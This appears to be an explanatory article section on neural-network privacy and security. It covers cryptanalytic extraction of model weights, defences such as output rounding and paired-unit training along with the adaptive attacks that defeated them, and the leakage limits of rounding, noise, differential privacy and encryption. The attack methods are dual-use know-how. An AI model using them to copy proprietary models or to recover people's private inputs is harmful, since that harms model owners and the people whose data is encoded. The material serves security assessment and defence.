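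An attacker who sees only a network's class labels can still recover its weights. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues follow the boundary between two classes until it bends, which happens where a hidden unit switches on or off. They report extracting all 935,370 weights and biases of an image classifier. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes how far the method scales. Units that are almost always active rarely produce a bend, and numerical errors build up in deeper layers, so it is still uncertain how well label-only attacks work in practice.

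An encoder is an easier target for the attacker than a classifier that returns only labels, because it outputs a list of numbers. When one hidden unit switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in proportion to that unit's weights. If the slopes of two outputs change by (2, 4) and (−1, −2), both changes are multiples of (1, 2), which gives the direction of the unit's weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) combines the changes in all the outputs to average out rounding errors. This improved the recovered weights without extra queries, particularly in the 32-bit format.

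The attacks also now work on deeper networks. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) consistently extracted at least eight layers, while earlier methods could barely extract three from networks of similar width. Some of these networks had only 8 or 16 units per layer. *Navigating the Deep* also reports recovering the signs of every layer's weights in a network with eight layers of 256 units, but the test for each layer supplied the correct weights of all earlier layers.

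Output rounding, a defence against extraction, shows why the attacker has to adapt. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded a network's outputs to multiples of 2⁻³¹, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average relative error was only about 10⁻¹⁰, but the 2020 attack stopped working because it measures slopes with tiny changes to the input. If the true slope is 3, moving the input by 10⁻¹⁰ changes the output by less than one rounding step, so the estimated slope is either 0 or about 4.7. Moving the input by 0.001 changes the output by 0.003, and the rounding barely affects the estimate. An adapted attack with longer steps recovered the networks.

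The second defence, described in *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025), trains pairs of hidden units to have similar weights, so that they should switch together and blur the attacker's measurements. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that units with similar weights often switch separately, so the measurements were still usable. The old attack sorted them wrongly because it treated two measurements as coming from the same unit if enough of their values agreed. It could therefore confuse the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) with (1, 2, 3, 9). Comparing all the values raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100% in six networks. This result covers only the first layer of small networks, and the signs of the weights still have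 to be recovered in a later step.

These results don't show that an attacker could copy a large modern encoder through queries, because the networks were small and the attackers could usually submit any input, without a limit on queries. A service that restricts queries and rejects odd inputs makes extraction harder. But a learned inverse works without the weights, and if the encoder runs in a phone app, the attacker already has them.

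### Rounding, fewer dimensions and noise

Designers can also remove information from the encoding itself by rounding its numbers, but this removes less than it seems to. If the face app reduced each of its 512 numbers to one bit, the encoding could still hold 512 bits, and telling a million people apart takes only 20. Rounding also flattens the gradient, so a naive inversion test can make the encoding look much safer than it is.

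An encoder that drops dimensions can make exact recovery of the input impossible and still reveal sensitive information. Suppose a patient's record has ten measurements and the encoder outputs only their average. Nobody can recover the ten measurements from the average without further knowledge, but if a disease raises all ten, the average may reveal the disease. A useful encoder keeps the dimensions that its task depends on, so the assessor should test whether the encoding reveals attributes related to that task.

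Added noise allows a calculation that covers every attacker. Suppose two inputs have encodings a distance D apart, and the encoder adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number. The best possible strategy for telling the inputs apart is to pick the closer encoding, which is right with probability

Φ(D/2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 1, this is 69% with σ = 1, 54% with σ = 5 and 52% with σ = 10. More computing power doesn't help.

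The limit applies to a single noisy encoding. If the app sends 100 encodings of the same photograph with fresh noise, averaging them reduces σ from 10 to 1 and raises the success rate from 52% back to 69%. The designer must also limit D for every possible pair of inputs, for example by clipping the encodings.

Differential privacy turns such a limit into a guarantee. In its strictest form, applied to each encoding separately, changing the input can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who sees one encoding can then win the two-message game with probability at most

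e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, and 99.97% for ε = 8, which is almost no limit. Gaussian noise satisfies a slightly looser version that allows a small probability of exceptions.

Wu and colleagues used a learned inverse to recover images from noisy gradients, and suggested that the real leak may be closer to the theoretical limit than weaker attacks implied. An assessor should therefore judge added noise by ε and the number of encodings released, even if known attacks fail long before they reach the limit.

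The limit also applies to the legitimate recipient. With ε = 0.1 and equal numbers of healthy and ill patients, no doctor or classifier could diagnose more than 52.5% of them correctly from one encoding each. Averages over many patients remain usable, so the method suits statistics better than individual diagnoses or face checks. The designer has to add the noise to the encodings, because training the encoder with differential privacy protects the people in its training set but doesn't hide a photograph that someone encodes later.

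### Encrypt outside the network

To keep a message from eavesdroppers, the network can compress it or extract features from it, and ordinary software can then encrypt the resulting bytes with AES in an authenticated mode, which also lets the recipient detect tampering. Each message needs a fresh value, called a nonce. The network itself doesn't need to hide anything, and its weights can be public, because secrecy depends on the AES key. Encryption has to come last because good ciphertext looks random and can't be compressed.

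Encrypting the 512 numbers protects them in transit but not from the recipient. The face server must decrypt them to compare them, so its operator sees the encoding. Running the comparison on the phone avoids this, if the phone's answer is enough for the service.

Two cryptographic methods can help when a server must compute on data it may not see. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with ciphertexts and return an encrypted result. Garbled circuits let two parties evaluate a function together without showing each other their inputs. Both methods make a large network much slower, and neither hides what the result reveals. Carlini and colleagues point out that designers of such systems often assume that the predictions leak little about the network. Even if every step was encrypted, a user who receives exact outputs can still try to extract the weights, and anyone else who sees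 the decrypted result can try to recover the input from it.

Standard encryption doesn't help a hospital that wants to publish X-rays for anyone to train on, because everyone who trains needs the key and can then see the originals. The hospital can give the key only to researchers it trusts, use a slower cryptographic protocol, or use differential privacy, which reduces accuracy.
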